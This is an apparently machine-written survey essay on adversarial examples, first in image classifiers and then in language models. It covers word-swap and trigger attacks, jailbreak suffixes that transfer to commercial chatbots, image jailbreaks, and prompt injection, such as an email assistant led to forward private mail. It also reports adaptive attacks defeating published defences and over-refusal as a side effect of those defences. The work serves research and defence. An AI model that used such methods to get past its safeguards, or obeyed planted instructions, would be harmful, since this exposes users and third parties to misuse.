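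Natural images may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier can classify points on this surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it, and that many directions lead off it. Leaving the surface can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because the attack on the spheres found errors without leaving it.

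### Too few training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. In their model of the data, each input is a list of d numbers. Each number's average differs slightly between the two classes, and the random noise in each number is much larger than that difference.

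Suppose d = 10,000, the averages are +1 and −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one example can use its 10,000 numbers as the weights of a linear classifier. Only about 58% of the weights have the right sign, but this small advantage adds up across all of them, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each number by 0.25 can exploit every weight, including those that are mostly noise, which is just enough to cancel the correct label's average lead. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to a fifth, and the same attack removes less than a third of the lead.

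The number of examples needed for robustness in this model grows with ε²√d, while one example is always enough for good clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can achieve robustness with far fewer examples.

They found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network classified almost all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. They argued that MNIST was easier because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier can remove small changes by rounding. In a black-and-white version of their theoretical model, rounding removed the need for extra training examples.

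More data did help later, though Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that the gains would level off. A shortage of data therefore seems to be part of the problem, but Bubeck and colleagues argue that it isn't the main part. They proved that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find it from relatively few examples.

### A robust classifier that is too hard to find

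Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that shows why a learner's limited computing time matters. They started with normally distributed noise in many dimensions and picked a few directions at random. Along these hidden directions, the two classes are far apart, but their averages, spreads and many more complicated statistics match those of the noise.

A learner that finds the hidden directions can classify robustly. An exhaustive search would find them from a modest number of examples, but could take exponential time. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from statistics of the data needs exponentially many measurements. Most standard methods work this way, including the gradient descent used to train deep networks. Yet when there is no attack, a simple linear classifier does well, because each input also contains a faint signal that reveals its label. An attacker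 can erase this signal with a small change.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extended the result to all efficient methods, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A robust classifier for its new task could withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient learner could find it. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) presents tasks in which robust classification is possible but inefficient.

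These proofs show that the obstacle can exist, but there is little evidence that it exists in this extreme form for photographs. Efficient learners can't get any useful robust accuracy on the tasks in the proofs, whereas adversarial training gets some on photographs.

Computationally hard problems could also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier that has many adversarial examples, but an attacker with realistic computing power would rarely find them. Unlike hiding the gradient, this would be a real defence if it worked for images.

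### A proved conflict between accuracy and robustness

The faint signal in Bubeck and colleagues' task is an example of a fragile feature, a pattern that predicts the label well but that a small change can reverse. Training for accuracy rewards any pattern that improves predictions, even one a person wouldn't notice. If photographs contain many fragile features, ordinary training will produce classifiers that depend on them.

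*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In the paper's setting, each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and thousands of faint ones. With 10,000 faint features, each might average +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with noise of standard deviation 1. One such feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can give a cat the faint features of a dog, but can hardly affect the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

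Some inputs have the strong feature of a cat and the faint features of a dog. Without an attack, such an input is a dog with a misleading strong feature, which 5% of dogs have. Under attack, it is usually a cat whose faint features the attacker has reversed, which the attacker can do to all of the 95% of cats with the right strong feature. The classifier can't tell these cases apart. If it answers "cat", it gains up to 19 correct answers under attack for each extra mistake on ordinary inputs (95/5 = 19).

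Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

In other tasks, accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe one where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training, which adds unlabelled data, removes the conflict in linear regression without noise. For photographs, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over the years, so at least some of it was avoidable.

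### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain fragile features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.

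Their main experiment trained a classifier on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image, either at random or by moving every label to the next one in the list.
3. Make a small change to the image so that the classifier gives it the new label. For CIFAR-10 they used an L2 bound of 0.5.
4. Store the altered image with its new label. A person would still see a cat, for example, but the label might now be "deer".
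5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They ran this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into nine kinds of animal:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
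| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The shifted labels are the harder test, because every cat in the training set now has the label "deer". A classifier that had learned what cats look like would label every cat in the test set a deer. To get 43.7% right, the new classifier must have learned from the small changes, so those changes contained real information that networks can use to recognize deer and other classes. In the version with random labels, Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features.

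In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched the original's, then gave it the original's label. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced 85.40% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an L2 bound of 0.5. On the original images, ordinary training gave 95.25% and 0%, and adversarial training gave 90.83% and 70.90%. Changing only the data therefore produced some robustness, but much less than adversarial training.

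Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) is about adversarial examples in networks with random weights, which have learned no features from data.

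### Features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of its own neuron. This is called superposition. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, so with more than n features, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time.

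An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 other features, and the network ignores any "dog" signal below 0.3. An ordinary picture of something else fully activates one or two of the 20 and produces a false signal of 0.1 or 0.2. If the attacker activates all 20 by 0.2 each, the false signal is 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the network responds as if the picture showed a dog. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

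Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active, since such a network stores more features when they are active less often. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

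For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They had to measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, images altered by an iterated attack activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images, while images altered by a one-step attack activated hardly any more than unaltered images.

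The fragile-feature explanation also predicts the result on robust networks, since a network that stops using fragile features has fewer to store. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) tested this connection in the same kind of small network. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, and the weak ones stood in for fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none.

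This result fits the idea that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, but the experiment's design made it likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack could change the input by about 1, so it could easily overwhelm them. In photographs, a fragile feature may be spread faintly across many pixels, and the small network has no such features. The network also reconstructs its input rather than labeling it.

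### Which explanations account for transfer?

The geometric proofs don't explain transfer, because they show that every classifier has errors near most inputs but not why two classifiers would share them. Schmidt and colleagues' proof does explain it, because a single change for each class is enough to defeat any classifier the learner produces.

Fragile features explain transfer most directly, because if the features are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to alter images, shifted the images' labels, and trained five network designs on the results. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned best from these images. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they neither transferred to other networks nor taught a new one anything useful.

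Shared features explain less well why targeted examples transferred poorly in Liu and colleagues' tests. If the changes mostly contained features of the target class that all networks use, other networks should have given the intended label more often. Many adversarial changes probably combine shared features with quirks of one network. Superposition would explain transfer only if separately trained networks made similar features overlap, which Gorton and Lewis's experiments did not test.

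### Do adversarial images affect people?

People usually recognise altered images easily, which is evidence that robust classifiers exist for photographs. But some adversarial images mislead people who see them only briefly.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, crafted images to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. They changed pixels by up to 32 brightness steps, which people could see but did not alter what the picture showed. Viewers saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the same change upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed most of its effect on networks.

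*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 38 people in an experiment of this kind. The adversarial images raised their error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control. Some of the increase may have occurred because the changes hid useful parts of the picture. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the control images.

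Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, each with about 390 people and no time limit. They showed two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes were between 2 and 16 brightness steps. People chose the version that networks rated as more cat-like roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Larger changes had a larger effect.

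Other studies used much stranger-looking images and reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to images such as television static and collages. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) found only weak agreement between people and machines, and suggests that people were guessing from colours and the choice of labels. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

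The experiments with paired pictures are better evidence about small changes to photographs, because both pictures show the same object and differ only by the small change. They suggest that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks rely on heavily. This supports the idea that adversarial changes contain real features, and makes it less likely that these changes are all accidents of one network's weights.

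### Combining the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a learner that ignores fragile features gets less information from each image, so it should need more images, as Schmidt and colleagues found. The fragile-features explanation is also compatible with superposition, because it concerns what a network learns, while superposition concerns how the network stores what it has learned. The experiments on photographs support the fragile-features explanation most strongly, but they don't rule out a geometric limit that current models have not yet reached.

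The explanations suggest different defences:

| Explanation | Suggested defence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Make far fewer ordinary errors, or let the classifier decline to answer | An attacker can still make it decline to answer on ordinary images |
| Too little data | Train on many more images | Robust accuracy may level off |
| Too much computing | Find a new kind of learning method, or make adversarial examples hard to find | The proofs use artificial tasks |
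| Fragile features | Train the model to ignore patterns that small changes can reverse | The model may lose clean accuracy |
| Superposition | Store fewer features, or use a larger network | Nobody can yet control superposition in a real network |

Adversarial training follows the fourth approach. Randomised smoothing may work for a similar reason, because noise should hide fragile features more than robust ones. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs larger networks. Superposition would explain this, but so would the need for a more complicated decision boundary. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real network without adversarial training and see whether the network became more robust.

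## 2017 to 2023: language models and the goal of harmful output

In 2004, spammers attacked text classifiers by swapping and adding words, without computing gradients. When neural networks became the standard way to classify text, researchers tried the gradient attacks that had succeeded on images. These were harder to use on text because an attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can change a pixel's brightness. Once language models could write whole answers, attackers sought information or actions that developers had trained the models to refuse, rather than wrong labels.

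### Replacing words instead of adjusting pixels

A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient shows how to adjust those numbers to change the output, but the adjusted numbers almost never match a real word. The attacker has to switch to another word's embedding instead, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used one gradient calculation to predict the effect of every possible replacement. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a film review negative, with a score 0.20 above the score for "positive", and the attacker wants to replace the word "good". To keep the arithmetic short, let the embedding be a single number, and let moving it by v change the lead by −v + v². The slope at v = 0 is −1, so the gradient predicts a change of −v:

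| Replacement for "good" | v | Predicted change | Actual change | New lead of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| terrific | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| great | 1.2 | −1.20 | +0.24 | 0.44 |

The gradient ranks "great" highest, but that word would make the classifier more certain of the correct label. Only "terrific" changes the label. An attacker can use the gradient to choose words to try, but has to run the classifier to find out whether they work.

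"HotFlip" describes an attack that replaces words in film reviews to make a classifier mislabel them. Replacing "good" with "bad" would change the correct label too, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. In one review, which called "Enigma" a good name for such a baffling film, they replaced "good" with "terrific". With one or two replacements, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

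Changing letters worked far better. People can usually read a misspelt word, but a network that reads letter by letter may treat it as a different word. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news articles into four subjects, changing at most 10% of the characters. The classifier mislabelled more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence, while people's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. After adversarial training, the attack still succeeded 69.32% of the time, down from 98.16%.

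### Words that mislead a model on any input

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found single perturbations that each changed a classifier's labels for most images. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for the equivalent in text, a short phrase that misleads a model when added to any input. Three words in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

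In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence did follow. The added words also transferred to a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used in their search, lowering its accuracy on these pairs by about 90 percentage points.

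They traced this result to the training data. Certain words appeared much more often in contradictions than in other sentences, and the models had learned to rely on them. The words that worked best in the attack were among those most strongly associated with the wrong label. These words are a clear case of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described in photographs, except that a person can read them and see why they are misleading.

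Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early language model that continues whatever text it receives. GPT-2 doesn't classify its input, so instead of trying to cause a wrong label, they looked for a phrase that made it write racist text. Of the 100 outputs they read, 63 contained explicitly racist statements. The phrase also worked 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 three times larger.

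The attack phrase was nonsense. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the embeddings of such phrases lay close to those of the hostile text the attack was meant to produce, which suggests that the model processes the nonsense as if it were meaningful hostile text. Strange wording is not a reliable sign of an attack, because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced phrases that misled classifiers but looked natural to people.

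### Refusal as a learned boundary

GPT-2's developers did not train it to decline anything. Developers of later chat models added refusal training, often by having people rate answers and then training the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. They wanted the model to decline harmful requests and answer everything else.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has a classification task. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set H of harmful requests and a probability B(x) that the model refuses request x. Ideally, B(x) would be 1 inside H and 0 outside it. Training covers only some examples, so the set of requests the model refuses only approximates H. If that set is too small, the model answers harmful requests, and if it is too large, the model refuses harmless ones. The hardest cases are pairs of requests on the same topic that differ only in intent, such as asking how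 a lock works and asking how to open a neighbour's lock unnoticed. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* found that needless refusals are closely tied to errors near the boundary between requests the model refuses and those it answers.

There is evidence that models compute something like a classifier's score. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a simple linear classifier can use a model's internal activity to predict accurately whether the model will refuse. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from models with refusal training into versions without it, and reports that a limited part of the network accounted for most of the refusal behaviour.

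An attacker therefore has a new decision boundary to cross and, like a spammer, wants to change how the model classifies a message while keeping the message's purpose. But a spammer succeeds once the filter delivers the message, while someone who wants forbidden instructions also needs the model to write them well enough to use.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and the harm falls on other people, such as the victims of a fraud the model helped plan. The user can type anything, however odd, because there is no other person in the conversation to deceive.

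In prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that a model reads, to make the model act against its user's wishes. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email assistant that forwards its user's private emails to an attacker after reading instructions in a message the attacker sent. The attacker usually has less freedom than in a jailbreak, because they control only the planted text and may have to hide it.

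Refusal training helps more against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. An injected instruction might tell the model to forward an email, which is a normal request, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't block it. The action is wrong only because the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. Conversely, a model that followed its user's wishes perfectly would resist prompt injection but comply with every jailbreak.

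### 2023: images succeed where text fails

By 2023 people had found many jailbreaks by hand, for instance by telling a chatbot that they were safety researchers who needed examples of forbidden text. Carlini and colleagues asked whether automatic search could do the same. They tested two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which could choose up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The aim was to make a model write a short toxic phrase in an otherwise harmless conversation. These are the success rates when the chosen tokens came after the user's question:

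| Model | Training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Neither chat nor safety training | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | Chat training only | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety training | 8% | 1% |

The attacks might have failed on Vicuna because it was robust or because they were too weak. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested the attacks on problems known to have a solution. For example, a language model nearly always predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack", but a few earlier contexts make it predict a closing bracket. They found such contexts for GPT-2 by trying huge numbers of them, then tested whether each attack could find one. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to choose, ARCA solved only 30.6%. The attacks' failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that it was robust.

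Attacks through images, by contrast, produced the toxic phrase every time when Carlini and colleagues tried them on four open models, two of them versions of Mini GPT-4. These chat models accept pictures, which a vision network converts into embeddings for the language model to process alongside the words. Pixels can change by small amounts, so the attack could use projected gradient descent, just as on an image classifier. Carlini and colleagues set no tight limit on the size of the change, but small changes were enough. The average L2 change ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA, the most vulnerable model, to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

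An image could make these models give any output an attacker wanted, so they could still produce harmful outputs despite refusal training. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would find text with the same effect.

### 2023: text that transfers to closed models

Later that year, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed the conjecture in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They automatically generated short, mostly meaningless strings of text and added them to harmful requests. One string, optimised on 25 requests, made Vicuna comply with 98% of 100 new ones. For Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, the figure was 84%, compared with 35% for the best earlier method.

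The greater surprise was that such text worked on commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues could not see. They optimised it on open models and tested it on 388 other harmful requests:

| Model | Request alone | With one added text | At least one of several added texts works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
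| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one answer. Zou and colleagues also scored PaLM 2 more leniently than the other models, drawing eight answers to each request and counting a success if any of them complied. The rates for OpenAI's models may be high partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

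Meade, Patel and Reddy, however, tested 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* and found that transfer among them was poor and inconsistent. An earlier version of the work, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reported that models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak with adversarial text, unlike models trained only to imitate example answers. The table above also shows large differences, with Claude 2 barely affected. Transfer did occur, but it depended heavily on the pair of models, so an attacker could not count on it for an unknown target.

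### Why meaningless text can prevent a refusal

Refusals tend to start with stock phrases such as "I cannot". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models before and after safety training, token by token, on harmful answers. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens. A model without safety training also appeared safe if its answer began with a refusal. This suggests that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins, so an attack needs to influence only the first few tokens.

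Researchers have also looked at what happens inside the model before it writes those words. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used a "refusal direction", the model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. In a simplified example, the activity consists of two numbers, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so the refusal direction is (2, 0). A harmful request that produces (2.5, 0.8) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.8 = 5 along this direction. If added text changes the activity to (1.5, 1.4), the score falls to 3. The text has also raised the second number by 0.6, which doesn't affect the score.

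Ball and colleagues measured these quantities for 10,000 added texts on each of four open models. Texts that pushed harder against the refusal direction worked on more requests, and requests that started with low scores were easier targets. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, which varied by model. Similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A text made for one harmful request can thus work on an unrelated one, because the model uses the same internal signal to refuse both.

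Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, explain how the signal may weaken. Just before a chat model answers, it processes a few markers that separate the user's message from the reply. At these markers, it gathers information from the earlier text through attention, a mechanism that gives some words more weight than others. In successful attacks, the added text contributed over 1.5 times as much there as other kinds of text did, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. When they blocked the path from the added text to the markers, the attacks consistently failed. Reducing the added text's influence at least halved the attacks' success rate, with little loss of usefulness on other tasks.

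These findings fit together, since a request that barely affects the model's computation is unlikely to trigger the refusal signal. The blocking experiment is the best evidence because changing the suspected cause stopped the attack. But both studies used small open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and studied text from one kind of automatic attack. Handwritten jailbreaks may work differently. Ben-Tov and colleagues included one type for comparison, and it dominated the model's attention less.

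### Do altered images transfer?

Altered images are easier to optimise than text, but they may transfer less well to closed models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested such images on more than 40 open models. An image always worked on the model it was made for, and one image could be made to work on eight models at once. But it had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision network or language model.

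Attacks transferred partially between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image made for one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Attacking eight very similar models together produced strong transfer to most of the closely related models tested, but few attackers have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

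Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Two networks can give identical answers to every input while storing information differently inside. A change to the input then affects both equally. A change to the internal numbers of one network generally means something else in the other. Gupta and colleagues worked this out for two networks whose internal numbers differ by a random rotation. If each has H internal numbers, the effect that carries over averages about

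√(2 / (πH))

of the original in size. For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2%, and half the time it points the wrong way. They argue that an image acts on a language model more like a change to its internal numbers than like text, because each model learns its own way of converting pictures into embeddings.

Their experiments support the distinction. Text attacks carried over between models that accept images, though success on a new model ranged from 0% to 100%. Attacks that altered the embeddings directly mostly worked only on the original model. The explanation still allows images to transfer between models that learn similar internal representations, and in the experiments they did when the similarity was high enough. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reported highly transferable attacks on leading models that process images. The failures of 2024 are therefore weak evidence that a closed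 model is safe from altered images.

Open models remain exposed because attackers can work on them directly. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that slightly altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests on the open model BLIP-2. Small businesses often use small models like this for routine tasks such as customer service.

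### No size limit and no correct label

Attacks on image classifiers limit how much the image can change so that its correct label stays the same. As *Position* points out, a jailbreak needs no such limit, because instructions for a bomb are forbidden whatever the user typed. An attacker may therefore add a word, write a long story or spread the request over a conversation. Without a bound ε on the size of the change, researchers cannot plot accuracy against that size or prove that no permitted change will succeed, and attacks that allow different kinds of changes are hard to compare.

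The correct label has gone as well. An evaluator can check automatically whether a classifier answered "cat", but a harmful answer can take countless forms, so someone or something has to judge it. The studies above used different judges:

| Study | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | The answer contained the chosen toxic phrase |
| Zou and colleagues | The model made a reasonable attempt at the task, with people judging where necessary |
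| Schaeffer and colleagues | A language model scored the answer for both harm and usefulness |
| Ball and colleagues | A language model judged that the jailbreak had worked |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | A trained classifier graded the answer at least 0.65 out of 1 |

Simple rules for judging whether an attack worked make obvious mistakes. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a word search counted it as a success when Vicuna wrote an insult, said it was joking and politely offered to help. A language model used as a judge can take context into account, and Ball and colleagues found that theirs agreed with people 98.65% of the time. But *Position* warns that many such judges count anything other than a refusal as harmful, and that attackers can fool the judges too. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers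 as the judge. Human judges are also imperfect, since few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

Prompt injection is easier to score when the attacker wants a specific action, such as sending an email, because an evaluator can check whether the assistant did it. A realistic test still requires a working assistant with tools, accounts and untrusted documents, which takes much more effort to build than a set of test images.

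*Position* also discusses the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model could withhold certain information from everyone, whereas a classifier must keep using the label "cat" for real cats. But an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, and a model that refused them all would be useless to many honest people.

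Researchers could restore some precision by studying narrower problems, such as attacks that may add only a fixed number of words. They have mostly preferred to study unrestricted attackers. This answers the old complaint that attackers don't need their changes to be invisible, but it leaves evaluators without a clear quantity to maximise. *Position* reports that people now often find stronger attacks than automatic methods do, whereas automatic methods did better on images.

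## 2023 to 2026: testing the safeguards of language models

By 2023 attackers could get past refusal training with automatically generated text, and nobody could list all the inputs a language model should withstand. Developers therefore added other safeguards, each of which depends on an assumption:

| Safeguard | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | The developer adds text telling the model to decline harmful requests or ignore orders in documents | The model keeps following this text while it processes the attacker's |
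| Training on known attacks | The developer trains the model to refuse attacks that worked in the past | New attacks will resemble old ones |
| Separate classifiers | Another model checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks harmful ones | The classifier recognises harmful content however the attacker disguises it |
| Limits on the system | Ordinary software restricts which tools, data and accounts the model can use | The developer can decide in advance which actions to allow |

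Added instructions are the easiest safeguard to add to a model. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) explain the weakness of this approach in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents as one sequence of tokens, so it has only the text itself to distinguish instructions from material to work on.

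Limits on the system are the only safeguard in the table that can work even if an attacker deceives every model involved. An email assistant that can't send mail can't forward private messages, whatever text an attacker plants in the inbox. But it could still write a false summary, and many people want an assistant that can send mail. Such limits also do little against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself and a developer can only restrict who may use the model.

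### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

Researchers often tested these safeguards with a static evaluation, running a collection of old jailbreaks against the defended model and counting how many worked. Many defences scored well on these tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

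Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much of this gap comes simply from letting the attacker try again. They used 300 harmful requests and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the static evaluation, the model received one fixed prompt per request. In the other test, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each:

| Defence | Success with one fixed prompt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
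| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| A reminder to decline harmful requests | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Marking the user's message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The attacker's first attempts worked about as often as the fixed prompts, so the increase came from later attempts. Seeing the model's replies helped less than one might expect. An attacker who learned only that each attempt had failed still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests against the strongest defence.

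If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for about 64% of requests (1 − 0.903¹⁰). The actual figure is lower, presumably because the defence handles some requests consistently well. But even a defence that rarely fails on a single attempt gives little protection when an attacker can easily make many. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests also ranked two defences in opposite order.

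Old test sets also stop being useful once undefended models refuse almost all the harmful requests in them. Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned two well-known collections because attackers' success rates against their undefended models were only 0.7% and 2.2%, so a useless defence would have looked excellent on either.

The strongest defence has the model re-read its own answer in a fresh context, without the attacker's text. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts written to resemble dangerous ones, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues say they aim to make attacks take more effort, not to prevent them. Their attacker was a small model, so a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

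Adaptive attacks have also defeated defences for agents, models that take actions such as clicking and typing on web pages. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested 21 agent-defence combinations. Some defences checked each proposed action against the user's task before allowing it. The attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights, and got the agent to complete a harmful action about 92% of the time on average. A model that checks actions is a classifier, so an attacker can deceive it, unlike a fixed rule that the agent may never download a file.

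### Are language models harder to defend than image classifiers?

In *Position*, Javier Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress, because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of adversarial images.

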